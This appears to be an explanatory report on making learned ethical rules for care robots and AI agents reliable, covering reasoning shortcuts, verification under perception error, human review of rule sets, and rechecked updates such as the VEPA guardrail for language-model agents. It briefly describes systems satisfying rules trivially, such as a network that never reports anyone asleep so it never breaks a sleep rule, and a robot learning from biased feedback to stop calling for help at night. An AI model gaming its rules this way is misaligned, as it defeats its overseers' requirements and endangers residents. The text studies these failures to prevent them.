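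*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (July 2026) also describes systems that satisfy constraints trivially. For instance, a network trained mainly to obey "never remind a sleeping resident" could satisfy this rule by never reporting that anyone is asleep.

### When shortcuts arise, and what prevents them

Marconato and colleagues identify four factors that determine whether a shortcut is possible: the rules, the situations in the training data, the training objective, and the functions the network can learn. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as when two concepts can be swapped without changing any answer.

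More data does not necessarily prevent shortcuts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, trained three kinds of system to say whether the number of ones among three bits was odd. The systems received the true bits as input, and the training data included every possible combination. In all 30 successful runs of each kind, the system learned a shortcut, but none did when the researchers made the systems process each bit separately.

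However, whether that remedy works depends on the task. A single network that reads each bit separately could still swap every 0 and 1. With three bits, the swap turns an odd number of 1s into an even number, so training rules it out, but with two bits the answer stays the same and training doesn't rule out the shortcut.

On real driving scenes, Marconato and colleagues scored a system's actions and 21 underlying concepts by F1, which accounts for both missed and false detections. Without concept labels, the system scored 71.4 out of 100 on actions but only 39.4 on concepts. With them, the concept score rose to 60.5 and the action score fell to 68.2. Choosing between the two versions by action score alone would therefore favor the one with the worse concepts.

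The main remedies all have a price, according to the overview by Marconato and colleagues.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts in training data | wrong concepts in the labelled cases | labels are expensive, and excluding every shortcut may require every combination of concepts |
| Add a rule, such as "red and green are never on together" | confusions that the new rule exposes | somebody has to find a true rule that breaks the symmetry, and there may be none |
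| Train on several tasks that share concepts | concepts that work for only one task | every task needs its own correct answers |
| Process each object separately | one object standing in for another | another program first has to separate the objects in the image |
| Require the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts | different things merging into one concept | swapped concepts can survive, and real street scenes are hard to reconstruct |

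Choosing extra tasks is harder than it looks. In a standard toy problem, a system has to add two handwritten digits. Suppose it learns only that a 4 and a 5 make 9, and that a 3 and a 2 make 5. It can get both sums right by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Asking for the products as well doesn't rule out every wrong reading, because a system that swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 still gets every sum and product right. The overview is mistaken in claiming that the products leave only the correct reading. Two more sums would do that, since 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the 5 and therefore the 4, and 5 + 3 = 8 fixes the 3 and therefore the 2.

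Software can count the possible shortcuts before training or check whether any exist. Designers can also train several networks and see whether they disagree about the concepts, which suggests a shortcut, although agreement does not rule one out.

None of this applies to a sleep detector that engineers trained separately on correctly labelled recordings. Its errors are ordinary ones that the home can measure. The danger is greatest when a system learns its concepts and rules together, because then neither fixes the other's meaning. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues expected such systems to have shortcuts too.

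### What the model says about people and physics

A model checker also needs a description of everything outside the robot. In the standard form that Manganaris and colleagues describe, someone must supply the possible states, the starting states, the actions, the states each action can lead to, and a labelling function that lists the predicates true in each state. In their example, a robot patrols an office building and must never enter the conference room while it is busy. The checker tests this requirement against the labels, so if the model labels a busy room as free, a route through the meeting passes the check.

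People are harder to describe correctly. Farrell and colleagues include a case study in which a robot hands a person a table leg and must let go only if the person's gaze, hand position and grip are right. The proof would be easy if the model assumed that these stay right until the robot lets go. But a real person can look away in the half-second between the check and the release, and the table leg could then fall on someone's foot.

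If the designers let the simulated person do anything at all, to avoid leaving anything out, they can prove hardly any useful requirement. They cannot prove, for example, that a robot will never touch a person, because the person might run into it. Probabilities are assumptions too, so the 2.9 per cent risk that Gross calculated for the blood bank holds only if daily demand follows the assumed pattern.

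Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, calls the difference between design-time models and the world the "reality gap", and regards the operating environment as arguably the biggest challenge outside the system itself. Luckcuck also cites a study in which researchers used a low-fidelity simulation to reproduce all but one of 33 bugs from a robot's field test. This shows that crude models are good for finding bugs, but not that they are good enough to prove there are none.

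### Verifying choices relative to beliefs

One reply is to prove a weaker requirement that depends on what the robot believes, such as "the robot never reminds a resident whom it believes to be asleep". Such a proof holds however bad the sensors are. Fisher and colleagues treat some autonomous systems as rational agents with beliefs, goals and intentions, so that a verifier can examine why the system acted as well as what it did. Dennis and colleagues' proof about the robot and the hole had this form, since it concerned what the robot came to believe about the person in danger.

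Luckcuck recommends that symbolic programs make the high-level decisions and that neural networks do only the jobs that suit them, such as classifying images. The architecture should stop the networks' failures from spreading to the rest of the system. Engineers can then test the networks with statistics and verify the decisions with logic.

This division is sensible and helps investigators decide what to repair, but it also makes the robot too easy to excuse. A nurse who wakes a patient because she did not bother to look is at fault even if she believed the patient was awake. A belief-relative requirement should therefore come with requirements about how the robot forms beliefs, for example that it must take a fresh reading before it speaks and treat an uncertain reading as "asleep" unless the dose is urgent. A solver can check those requirements too, but it cannot determine how often a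 fresh reading is wrong.

### Putting perception errors into the proof

Another reply is to include the error rates in the model. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) reviews earlier work that did this for taxiing aircraft. That work used a confusion matrix, a table of how often a network mistakes each condition for each of the others. The sleep detector's two error rates form a very small confusion matrix.

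Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, allow for the fact that nobody knows these rates exactly. Their running example is a version of the MountainCar task in which one neural network estimates the car's position, on a scale from −1.2 to 0.6, from a picture of the scene. Another uses that estimate and the car's true velocity to choose among three actions. The method has three steps:

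1. Record many runs and calculate a range for the probability of each perception error, instead of a single figure.
2. Have a probabilistic model checker find the lowest probability of meeting the requirement that is consistent with those ranges.
3. Collect data in the place where the system will work, and calculate the probability that its behaviour there falls within the ranges.

The result is a guarantee, with a given confidence, that the system is safe with at least a given probability. Peper and colleagues report that the third step reliably distinguished familiar environments from altered ones.

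Suppose the care home's 2 per cent error rate came from 1,000 checks on sleeping residents, 20 of them wrong. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.2 to 3.1 per cent, so the home should plan for up to 226 wakings a year instead of 146. Suppose the home then opens a new wing with thicker mattresses, where the detector gets nine of 200 checks wrong. If the home had no prior opinion about the new wing's error rate, there is now only about a one in ten chance that this rate lies within the old range. The old guarantee may still hold in the new wing, but the home should not rely on it.

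The mountain car is an easy case for perception because vision supplies only one number and the velocity is exact. The other case study was a synthetic waypoint-following task. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) also verifies camera-based controllers, by replacing the camera with a program that generates an image from the system's state. Its four benchmarks are simulations of a braking car, a cart-pole, a mountain car and a pendulum. Determining what a camera sees in a bedroom would take far more numbers than the few that completely describe a pendulum's state.

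### Monitoring the assumptions

Designers can also have the robot check its assumptions as it works. Farrell and colleagues describe a case study in which a spacecraft must grasp debris with a robotic arm while meeting 20 requirements. Run-time monitors detected faults that the researchers deliberately introduced. In experiments on a physical testbed, hardware limits interfered with some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

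A monitor needs information from a source other than the faulty component. If the bed sensor wrongly reports that a resident is awake, a monitor that reads only that sensor will miss the error, but a microphone that picks up snoring could reveal it. The robot then has to decide how to act on the conflicting readings, and waiting may be the wrong choice if the dose is urgent.

### When the predicate is the ethical question

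All three replies work best for a predicate like "asleep", because a sleep laboratory could establish the truth with reasonable certainty. "Refused" is less clear, because a resident who pushes the cup away may be refusing the tablet or may just dislike the water. Consent also requires that she understands what she is agreeing to and that nobody is pressuring her, and a microphone recording of the word "yes" doesn't establish either condition.

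"Harm" is even harder to detect, since it often depends on what happens later and on what the person values. Luckcuck quotes a British standard for robots, BS 8611, which defines ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal and environmental well-being. A designer could easily write "never cause ethical harm" as a short, readable formula with one predicate, but nearly all of the ethics would be in the detector that determines whether the predicate is true.

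An error rate is hard even to define for such predicates. Suppose two nurses watch 100 recordings and disagree in 15 of them about whether the resident consented. A detector will contradict one of the nurses on each of those 15, so its average error rate, measured against both, cannot be below 7.5 per cent, however well it is built. The home could use one nurse's judgments as the standard, but the error rate would then measure only how often the detector disagrees with her.

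Rules differ in how much of their difficulty lies in the predicates. In "do not wake a sleeping resident unless the dose is urgent", much of the ethics is in the exception, which people can read and debate, although a doctor needs to define "urgent". The rule "do not treat anyone without consent" is hardly controversial, and almost every hard case is about whether the person has consented. Proofs about learned rules are therefore much more useful for the first kind of rule than for the second.

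Designers can leave some of the loaded predicates for people to judge. DAISY, a hospital triage system in Farrell and colleagues' report, applies clinicians' rules to vital signs, demographic details, reported symptoms and anatomical information, then leaves the final judgement to a clinician. A care robot could likewise record that a resident pushed the cup away and ask a nurse whether that was a refusal. When nobody is available, the robot has to use a proxy such as "said no in the last hour". The rule should then use those words, because a nurse who reads "refused" may take it to mean something other than what the detector measures.

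## Whether people can read and check learned rules

Even if a nurse correctly understands every condition in the care robot's rules, her approval is evidence that the rules are good only if she would have noticed a bad one. The reply to Robbins's "catch" depends on the assumption that nurses can notice bad rules.

Experiments with readers show that a symbolic rule can help people work out a single decision. Judging whether a set of rules could ever lead to something bad is much harder, even for people trained in logic. These findings only partly support the assumption, made by many researchers, that people can understand rules simply because they are symbolic.

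### Judging specifications for a game

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to check specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red opponents, who never moved. Participants saw the starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic (STL), a form of temporal logic with time intervals and numerical thresholds. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win for blue.

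For example, a specification might require blue to avoid red and reach the flag, but not to bring the flag home. Some plans satisfy it and win, but others satisfy it and stop at the flag, so the specification is invalid. A specification is also invalid if no plan can satisfy it. Participants chose between "valid" and these two kinds of "invalid".

After instructions and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 specifications and earned extra money for correct answers. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random would give about 33 per cent, while someone who answered "valid" every time could expect to score 50 per cent, because half of the specifications were valid.

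Participants usually judged specifications valid, even those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. A nurse could make the same mistake by approving the robot's rules after imagining one ordinary evening when they work well.

Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the text, but neither format nor complexity made a significant difference to their accuracy. All the specifications were fairly short, though, with 17 to 49 symbols. People who knew more about formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The most knowledgeable group was about as confident when wrong as when right.

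Siu and colleagues also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned both temporal logic and interpretability or a similar term. They found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Three cited social-science research to support the claim, and none had tested it on anyone other than the authors.

The experiment has limits, most of which Siu and colleagues acknowledge. Participants were new to the task, did not know how often specifications were valid, and risked little by approving a bad one. Only 13 of the 62 counted as familiar with formal methods. The care robot's three rules are also simpler than formulas with time intervals. No group judged an opaque policy, so the results do not show that people would do better with a neural network, which they could hardly read. Still, the experiment shows that people may be unable to check a specification even after someone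 has translated its symbols into English.

Trained readers seem to do better on narrower questions. Siu and colleagues cite a study of students taking a course on specification and verification. When reading a language called Z, the students correctly interpreted symbols 89 per cent of the time, logical implications 79 per cent and incomplete operations 63 per cent.

Siu and colleagues also reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues, whose participants already knew temporal logic and judged whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. Those participants were more accurate than the capture-the-flag players, perhaps partly because they chose between two answers instead of three. They too tended to have more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match.

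### Training readers, or asking them something easier

In *STL*, a follow-up to the capture-the-flag experiment, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's performance with active learning, a standard teaching method. The subtitle, "Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)", indicates that the difficulty remained.

Siu and colleagues suspect that practice in breaking rules may be more useful than practice in writing them, and suggest learning from how auditors train. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a study with a similar idea, in which participants watch demonstrations of a robot's behaviour and then take tests in new environments. One group predicts what the robot will do, while others explain its behaviour or work with erroneous examples. Someone who learns to predict a robot well knows what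 behaviour she is judging, but she still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

Designers could also ask people to judge examples instead of reading formulas. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user labels sequences of events as acceptable or unacceptable, one at a time, and the program discards every candidate formula that conflicts with a label. (In this kind of active learning, the program is the learner.) If each label eliminated half of the remaining candidates, 20 labels would be enough to pick one formula out of a million. However, a careless label can eliminate the right formula, and the program cannot find a formula that was never among the candidates.

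### Michie's three criteria

The best evidence in favour of learned rules comes from research on an old proposal. In 1988, the machine-learning pioneer Donald Michie set out three criteria for a learning program:

- **Weak:** its predictions improve as it receives more data.
- **Strong:** it also expresses what it has learned in symbols.
- **Ultra-strong:** it also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than people who have studied only the data.

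GenEth meets the strong criterion because it produces readable clauses. Its test with ethicists does not show that it meets the ultra-strong criterion, because the ethicists answered questions about cases without using the clauses.

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, developed a way to measure whether a program meets Michie's ultra-strong criterion. They modelled it on school comprehension tests, in which a child reads a passage and answers questions about it. Here, a person briefly studies a set of logical rules and then applies them to new cases. The average accuracy is the measure of how comprehensible the rules are. One of their examples has two definitions, which in ordinary English are:

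- p(X, Y) is true if there is someone, Z, such that p1(X, Z) and p1(Z, Y) are both true.
- p1(X, Y) is true if X is the father or mother of Y.

In their first experiment, Muggleton and colleagues found that anonymous names affected how well people understood rules, as did the rules' complexity. For example, suppose a rule uses p1 for "parent" and p for "grandparent". If John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, then p(John, Harry) is true, which would be trivial to see if the rule used the English words. The finding supports the worry that people will struggle with rules in which an ILP program has invented conditions with names such as "inv1".

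In the second experiment, an ILP program called Metagol learned the definition of a relation from examples. People who saw only the examples could not learn the relation, but those who received Metagol's definition could apply it correctly to new cases. Some concepts therefore seem hard for people to discover but easy to use once they have a definition. So nurses in a care home might be able to apply a rule that they would never have found in several hundred of their own verdicts.

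However, the participants only had to apply the definition, not decide whether it was a good one. A nurse may understand the rule "if medication is due, remind" well enough to accurately predict what it will do for each resident, but still not ask whether it should apply to a resident who is asleep.

The format of the rules can also matter, despite the result for capture the flag. Muggleton and colleagues describe an earlier comparison between decision lists, which are ordered like BASIL's policies, and decision sets, which are not. Participants were three times as accurate at describing what a model did when they had a decision set rather than a decision list. In another study, people did better with decision tables than with the other formats tested.

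### When explanations help and when they harm

*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) uses a game that is equivalent to noughts and crosses but looks different. The board has three islands with three territories each. A player wins by holding all the territories on one island or three territories with the same resource. A player has a "pair" when they hold two of the three territories needed for a win and the third is still free.

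An ILP program learned how to win from different positions, and the researchers turned its rules into explanations with text and pictures:

- To win in one move, take the territory that completes a set of three.
- To win in two moves, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three moves, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, such that once your opponent has blocked it you can win in two.

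Ai and colleagues compared 58 people recruited online with middling scores on an initial test. Half received the explanations during training, and the other half saw only which moves were right. The group with explanations did better afterwards on positions where a win took two moves (p = 0.028). The same group's performance on three-move wins fell after training (p = 0.005). The explanations made no significant difference to one-move wins.

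Ai and colleagues propose a "cognitive window" to explain this pattern. A useful explanation must be small enough for people to learn, and following it must take less mental effort than solving the problem without it. The explanation of a one-move win saves no effort. The rule for a three-move win has seven clauses when written out in full, but participants' descriptions of their own play suggested that they could manage about two, or four in a sample of students.

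The evidence for the window is still thin. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect, and the positive and negative results both come from one sample of 58 people. If the idea is right, a tree with 385 leaves falls outside the window, though the care robot's three rules may well fall within it.

Breaking the material into stages may help. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which participants had to arrange fruits by weight, using a balance to compare two at a time. Some learned to merge two sorted rows into one and then to sort a whole row, while others learned the tasks in the opposite order. About half of each group also received explanations of merging that were based on learned rules. The researchers recruited 124 people and analysed the results of the 79 whose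 scores on a reasoning test were close to the average.

People who learned merging first were better at sorting (p = 0.001), but the explanations had no significant effect on test scores for either task. The explanations may have affected how people sorted. Among the 20 participants who learned merging first and received explanations, the number who used something like quicksort, an efficient sorting method, rose from seven in training to 13 in the test. But among the 20 who learned merging first without explanations, the number who used something like merge sort, another efficient method, also rose, from two to nine. The evidence that teaching order helped is therefore stronger than the evidence that explanations did.

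### Explanations written by language models

In those two studies, people had to prepare templates or adjust the wording to turn the rules into explanations. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this instead. Participants had to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that would rule out the most possible locations. An ILP program learned rules for choosing these tests, and language models explained the rules in plain English. The researchers checked the best-rated explanations and chose which to use.

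Of the 144 participants analysed, 40 learned from practice with feedback, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts instead. The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related tasks, which involved blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list.

Ai and colleagues then found that, among the 56 people who had done better on the first question, the experts' explanations improved performance on circuits compared with practice alone (p = 0.046) and with the language models' explanations (p = 0.038). This analysis was exploratory and the subgroup was small, so it needs to be repeated. The researchers think the experts' explanations worked better because they were short and focused on the main decision rule.

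Language models acting as judges, however, rated the generated explanations above the templates that researchers had written for the earlier game and sorting studies. The comparison is indirect, since people in the circuit study never saw those templates. Still, a high rating from a language model did not mean that an explanation would help people. This weakens part of the evidence about ORCAID, because Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used language models to rate how readable its rules were. The generated explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which are no longer current. Newer models may write better explanations, but these would need to be tested on people.

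### Convincing reasons and redundant ones

People may also approve a rule because it sounds convincing. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) distinguishes comprehensible rules, which people can apply with few mistakes, from plausible ones, which people accept as explanations. Its 390 participants made nearly 3,000 judgments of learned rules. They did not generally prefer shorter rules, and in two of the four subject areas they preferred longer ones.

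Fürnkranz and colleagues relate this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description to be more probable than a simpler one, although added detail can never make it more probable. "If the resident is asleep, calm and breathing evenly, wait" may sound better than "if the resident is asleep, wait", but the longer rule does not protect a resident who is asleep and snoring.

Decision trees can add unnecessary conditions of their own. The following tree gives exactly the same policy as the care robot's three original rules:

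- Is the resident asleep?
  - Yes. Is there an emergency?
    - Yes: call for help.
    - No: wait.
  - No. Is there an emergency?
    - Yes: call for help.
    - No. Is medication due?
      - No: wait.
      - Yes. Has she refused?
        - Yes: wait.
        - No: remind.

The obvious way to explain a decision is to list the answers on the path that led to it. An answer can be left out if every situation that fits the remaining answers still leads to the same action.

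| Answers on the path | Action | Answers that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| asleep, emergency | call for help | emergency |
| asleep, no emergency | wait | asleep, no emergency |
| awake, emergency | call for help | emergency |
| awake, no emergency, not due | wait | no emergency, not due |
| awake, no emergency, due, refused | wait | no emergency, refused |
| awake, no emergency, due, not refused | remind | all four |

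Four of the six paths contain at least one redundant answer. The robot might tell a resident, "I waited because you were awake, there was no emergency, your dose was due and you had refused." Every part of this explanation is true, and it correctly reports the path through the tree. But it wrongly suggests that the robot might have reminded her if she had been asleep.

Testing for emergencies first would shorten the two paths that end in a call for help, but some redundancy would remain. The tree would still have to test for sleep, medication and refusal in some order before the agent could give a reminder. If a later test leads the agent to wait, the path includes earlier results that made no difference.

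In *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva showed that a path can be arbitrarily longer than the reason it contains, and that a program can quickly find a reason from which no condition can be removed. The robot can therefore give the resident a shorter explanation without changing its policy. An engineer looking for a fault may still want the whole path.

### What a nurse's approval is worth

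None of these experiments tested nurses on rules for a care robot. A nurse would probably do much better with three short rules about tablets than people did with capture the flag, especially if she also had a table of every situation and action. With 30 perceptions, the table would be too large to read, and she would have to judge consequences that she could not list.

A nurse's bias towards approval makes her judgment less informative. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten out of 100 learned rule sets are seriously faulty, and that nurses approve 80 per cent of the sound sets and 60 per cent of the faulty ones. They approve 72 sound sets and six faulty ones, so just under 8 per cent of the approved sets are faulty, compared with 10 per cent before review. They also reject 18 sound sets. Adding more nurses will not help much if they all overlook the same faults.

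The home can get more useful answers from its nurses by asking them different questions. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people example executions alongside a specification, or asking which of several specifications is valid instead of whether a particular one is. A solver could supply the examples. Given the reminder rule with and without "not emergency", it would return a case where only one version gives a reminder, such as a resident who is choking when her dose is due. A nurse can say what the robot should do for that resident without knowing any logic.

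This method still depends on people to think of the alternatives or requirements that the solver compares. Nurses should therefore read the rules too, since they may notice that nobody has considered a resident who is in pain. But the home should test how well they notice such omissions, for instance by including some rule sets with known faults. If the nurses approve most of those, the home has little reason to rely on their approval of the rest.

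## Why agents are asked to keep learning, and how changed rules are rechecked

Suppose the nurses approve the care robot's rules and a solver confirms that they meet the home's requirements. A month later, a new resident asks the robot to wake her for her tablets, a doctor prescribes a drug with stricter timing, and a family complains about interrupted visits. The rules are now wrong for all three cases, even though the nurses and the solver made no mistakes. Someone has to change the rules, or the robot has to learn new ones.

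### The case for learning after release

Agents are asked to keep learning partly because norms vary and change. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, Alcaraz (2026) points out that norms differ between cultures and situations, and that some emerge only as people deal with each other repeatedly. Neufeld and colleagues add that norms shift over time, so a machine needs some way to update what it treats as acceptable.

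Agents are also asked to keep learning because designers cannot foresee every situation in which a rule will apply. Costantini (2024), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, gives the example of confronting a criminal. In a video game the player may shoot, though perhaps not while small children are watching. In real life a citizen may shout or call the police, while a police officer may make an arrest. Designers can supply the general rules, but Costantini expects agents to learn some of their applications. The earlier work on chatbots at L'Aquila was done for the same reason.

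Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen made a more philosophical case in *Moral Machines* (2008), drawing on Aristotle's view that people can be taught intellectual virtues but acquire moral virtues through habit and practice. A machine might likewise need both explicit principles and experience.

These arguments show that the rules have to change, but not that the robot should change them. Residents could fill in a form about when they want to be left alone, and a nurse could enter the answers. Learning is useful mainly where people can't say in advance what they want but can recognise a mistake when they see one. This was also the best reply to Robbins's objection to learned rules.

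### Bad lessons and expired proofs

A robot that keeps learning can learn the wrong things. Suppose the night staff are tired of false alarms and mark every call for help the robot makes after midnight as a mistake. The robot would learn not to call for help at night, because that rule fits all the feedback it received. Costantini, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also worries that experience may lead agents to form new goals that conflict with the principles their designers thought they had built in.

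Learning also invalidates earlier proofs, because a proof covers only the rules that someone checked. Suppose the robot acquires a fifth perception, whether the dose is a vital heart tablet, and learns a new rule that takes priority over all the others except the one about emergencies:

remind ← heart tablet due, asleep

Once the rules change, the old proof that the robot never reminds a sleeping resident no longer holds. That is a small problem in itself, because a solver can repeat the check in seconds and could do so every night. Human review is slower, and no nurse will reread the rules that often.

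The solver can reduce the nurses' work by listing only the situations in which the old and new rules lead to different actions. There are two here, and in both a heart tablet is due, the resident is asleep and there is no emergency, but she has refused the tablet in only one. A nurse who sees that case will notice that the robot now wakes people to remind them of a dose they have already refused.

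Deciding what to do when the recheck fails is harder. The new rule breaks the requirement about sleeping residents, but the doctors may well want the rule, at least for residents who have not refused. If the norm has changed, the requirement is out of date and the checker will reject a good update. The home therefore needs to decide which requirements the robot's learning may never override and which ones people should reconsider when an update violates them.

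### Checking each change before it takes effect

The ILP program ILED already revised a chatbot's rules as new cases arrived. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, added a formal check before revised rules take effect. Their system is a guardrail for language-model agents, which can send emails or edit records. It allows or refuses each action the agent proposes.

A language model first turns the proposed action into a "typed event", a record with eight fields: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. The fields take their values from fixed lists, which include "unknown". A rule pairs some conditions on these fields with a decision, for example:

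refuse ← data is confidential, recipient is external

If no rule applies, the policy abstains.

Nguyen and colleagues define two ways an update can go wrong. Two rules conflict if they give opposite decisions and at least one possible event meets the conditions of both. A new policy regresses on an event if the old policy decided it correctly and the new one decides it incorrectly.

In the care home, "refuse a reminder if the resident is asleep" conflicts with "allow a reminder if a heart tablet is due", because both conditions can hold at once. VEPA's rules have no "unless" clause and no order of priority, so one of the two needs an extra condition. Conflicts are easy to detect because each condition limits one field to certain values, so two rules overlap exactly when every field has a value that both accept.

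An update then proceeds as follows:

1. The system receives feedback on some of the agent's recent actions, labelling each as one to allow or one to refuse.
2. A language model sees cases that the current rules get wrong or do not cover, along with cases they get right. It proposes an edit, which may add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules.
3. A deterministic checker rejects the edit if a rule is malformed or if two rules conflict. It returns an example of the conflict so that the model can try again.
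4. The program gives each surviving candidate one score for repairing failures and another for preserving correct decisions. After up to 30 proposals, it picks the candidate whose lower score is highest.
5. A new rule affects decisions only once enough cases support it.

The checker rejects any candidate with conflicts, but a candidate that breaks previously correct decisions only gets a lower score. Suppose the old rules got 900 cases right and ten wrong. One candidate repairs nine of the ten failures but breaks 90 correct decisions. Another repairs eight and breaks none. If the scores were simple proportions, the first candidate would score 0.9 on both the old failures and the old successes, while the second would score 0.8 and 1.0. The program compares each candidate's lower score, so it would pick the first and accept 90 new mistakes to repair one more old one. (VEPA uses F1 scores, but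 these are also averages that ignore the difference in size between the two groups.) The evidence requirement would probably stop such a bad rule from acting, but the old rules it replaced would be gone.

"Verified" also has a narrower meaning here than in the proofs about VIPER's trees. VEPA's checker confirms that the rules are well formed and consistent with each other, but it doesn't check them against any outside requirement, so a policy with the single rule "allow everything" would pass. The care home could add its own requirements to the checker, because the rules are simple enough for the solver-based check. It could also list cases, such as a resident choking, that every update must handle correctly.

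Under the evidence requirement, a rule takes effect when VEPA's median estimate of its error rate falls to 5 per cent or less. VEPA starts by treating every possible error rate as equally likely, then updates the estimate with each labelled case the rule covers.

| Cases that contradict the rule | Supporting cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13 |
| 1 | about 32 |
| 2 | about 51 |

If a rule has just taken effect with 13 supporting cases, a single contradiction suspends it until more support arrives. Thirteen cases are weak evidence because they leave a 49 per cent chance that the rule's true error rate is above 5 per cent. Being 95 per cent sure that the rate is below 5 per cent would take 58 supporting cases and no contradictions. Nguyen and colleagues chose the median so that rules could take effect quickly when feedback is scarce. They also admit that the cases used to write a rule count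 again as evidence for it, which makes the estimate optimistic.

Any such threshold takes a long time to reach when the situation is rare. If a resident has an emergency one night in 1,000, a robot that served only her would need about 35 years to encounter 13 emergencies. A robot serving 40 such residents would need about 11 months. Both are too long to wait for a rule about calling for help, which is another reason for designers to write that rule by hand.

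### How well VEPA's rules performed

Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on three benchmarks with 3,293 recorded examples of agent behaviour, each labelled safe or unsafe. In each round, the system decided new cases, then received the correct labels for half of them. By the last round, its active rules covered between 80 and 89 per cent of new cases, depending on the benchmark. On the covered cases, it reached F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.76 on two of the benchmarks, which were 0.02 and 0.09 higher than the strongest alternative.

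If safe and unsafe cases were about equally common among those the rules covered, a score of 0.81 means roughly one decision in five was wrong. That is far more than the 5 per cent that the evidence requirement is meant to allow. Reusing evidence may explain part of the gap, and the scores are cumulative, so they include early rounds when the rules were less developed.

On a mixture of all three benchmarks, VEPA scored 0.86 on covered cases. The next best method, which stores its lessons in ordinary language and has a language model interpret them, scored 0.80. Updates turned 3.8 per cent of VEPA's previously correct decisions into mistakes, compared with 8.5 per cent for that method and 12.7 per cent for RIPPER, a conventional rule learner. When a tenth of the feedback was wrong, VEPA scored 0.81 and the next best adaptive language-model guardrail scored 0.77.

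The checker contributed most to these results. In a test that counted abstentions as errors, the final F1 score fell by 0.13 without the checker and by 0.03 without the evidence requirement. This is encouraging for symbolic rules, because a program can find conflicts between lessons only if the lessons have fixed meanings.

VEPA guarantees that its active rules never contradict each other and always give the same decision for the same typed event. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee applies only after a language model has converted the action into an event, so it depends on how the model interprets the action, just as the care robot's proof depended on the sleep detector.

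The fields and their values are fixed too, so VEPA can learn new combinations of them but not new concepts. The rules also cannot refer to sequences of events, such as a refusal followed by another reminder.

Checking an event against a typical rule takes only about a quarter of a millisecond. A bigger drawback is that VEPA's rules leave between 11 and 20 per cent of cases undecided, and a language model has to decide those without any formal guarantee.

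### Fixed norms above a learning policy

Designers can avoid rechecking the norms by preventing the learner from changing them. Neufeld and colleagues do this with a "normative supervisor", which includes the deontic reasoner they put in an agent's control loop. At each step, the supervisor receives the current situation and the available actions, and removes those the norms forbid. The agent then takes the remaining action that its policy rates highest.

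If every action is forbidden, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil by counting how many norms each action would comply with and how many it would violate. The count treats all norms alike, so waking one resident and leaving another on the floor would tie if each broke a single norm, unless the designers had given one norm priority.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on the video game Pac-Man. The player wins by eating all the food pellets in a maze while avoiding two ghosts. After eating a "power pellet", the player can eat the ghosts for a while, for 200 points each. The researchers trained a policy on 250 games, in which it learned to hunt edible ghosts, then had it play 1,000 games under each of several sets of norms.

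| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Vegan: eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Vegetarian: eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, none of them blue |
| Vegan, and stay off the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Vegan, and stay out of the areas around them | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The player scored fewer points from ghosts under the vegan norm but won almost as often. The norms were also easy to change. The researchers turned the vegan player into a vegetarian by deleting one rule, without retraining the policy. They would have had to retrain it if they had put the norm into the rewards.

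The vegan player still ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games. The supervisor's log showed that this nearly always happened when the player was in a corridor with an edible ghost on each side, so that every move risked eating one. The supervisor guarantees only that the agent never takes a forbidden action while a permitted one is available. Because it checks only the next action, it cannot stop the agent from entering the corridor.

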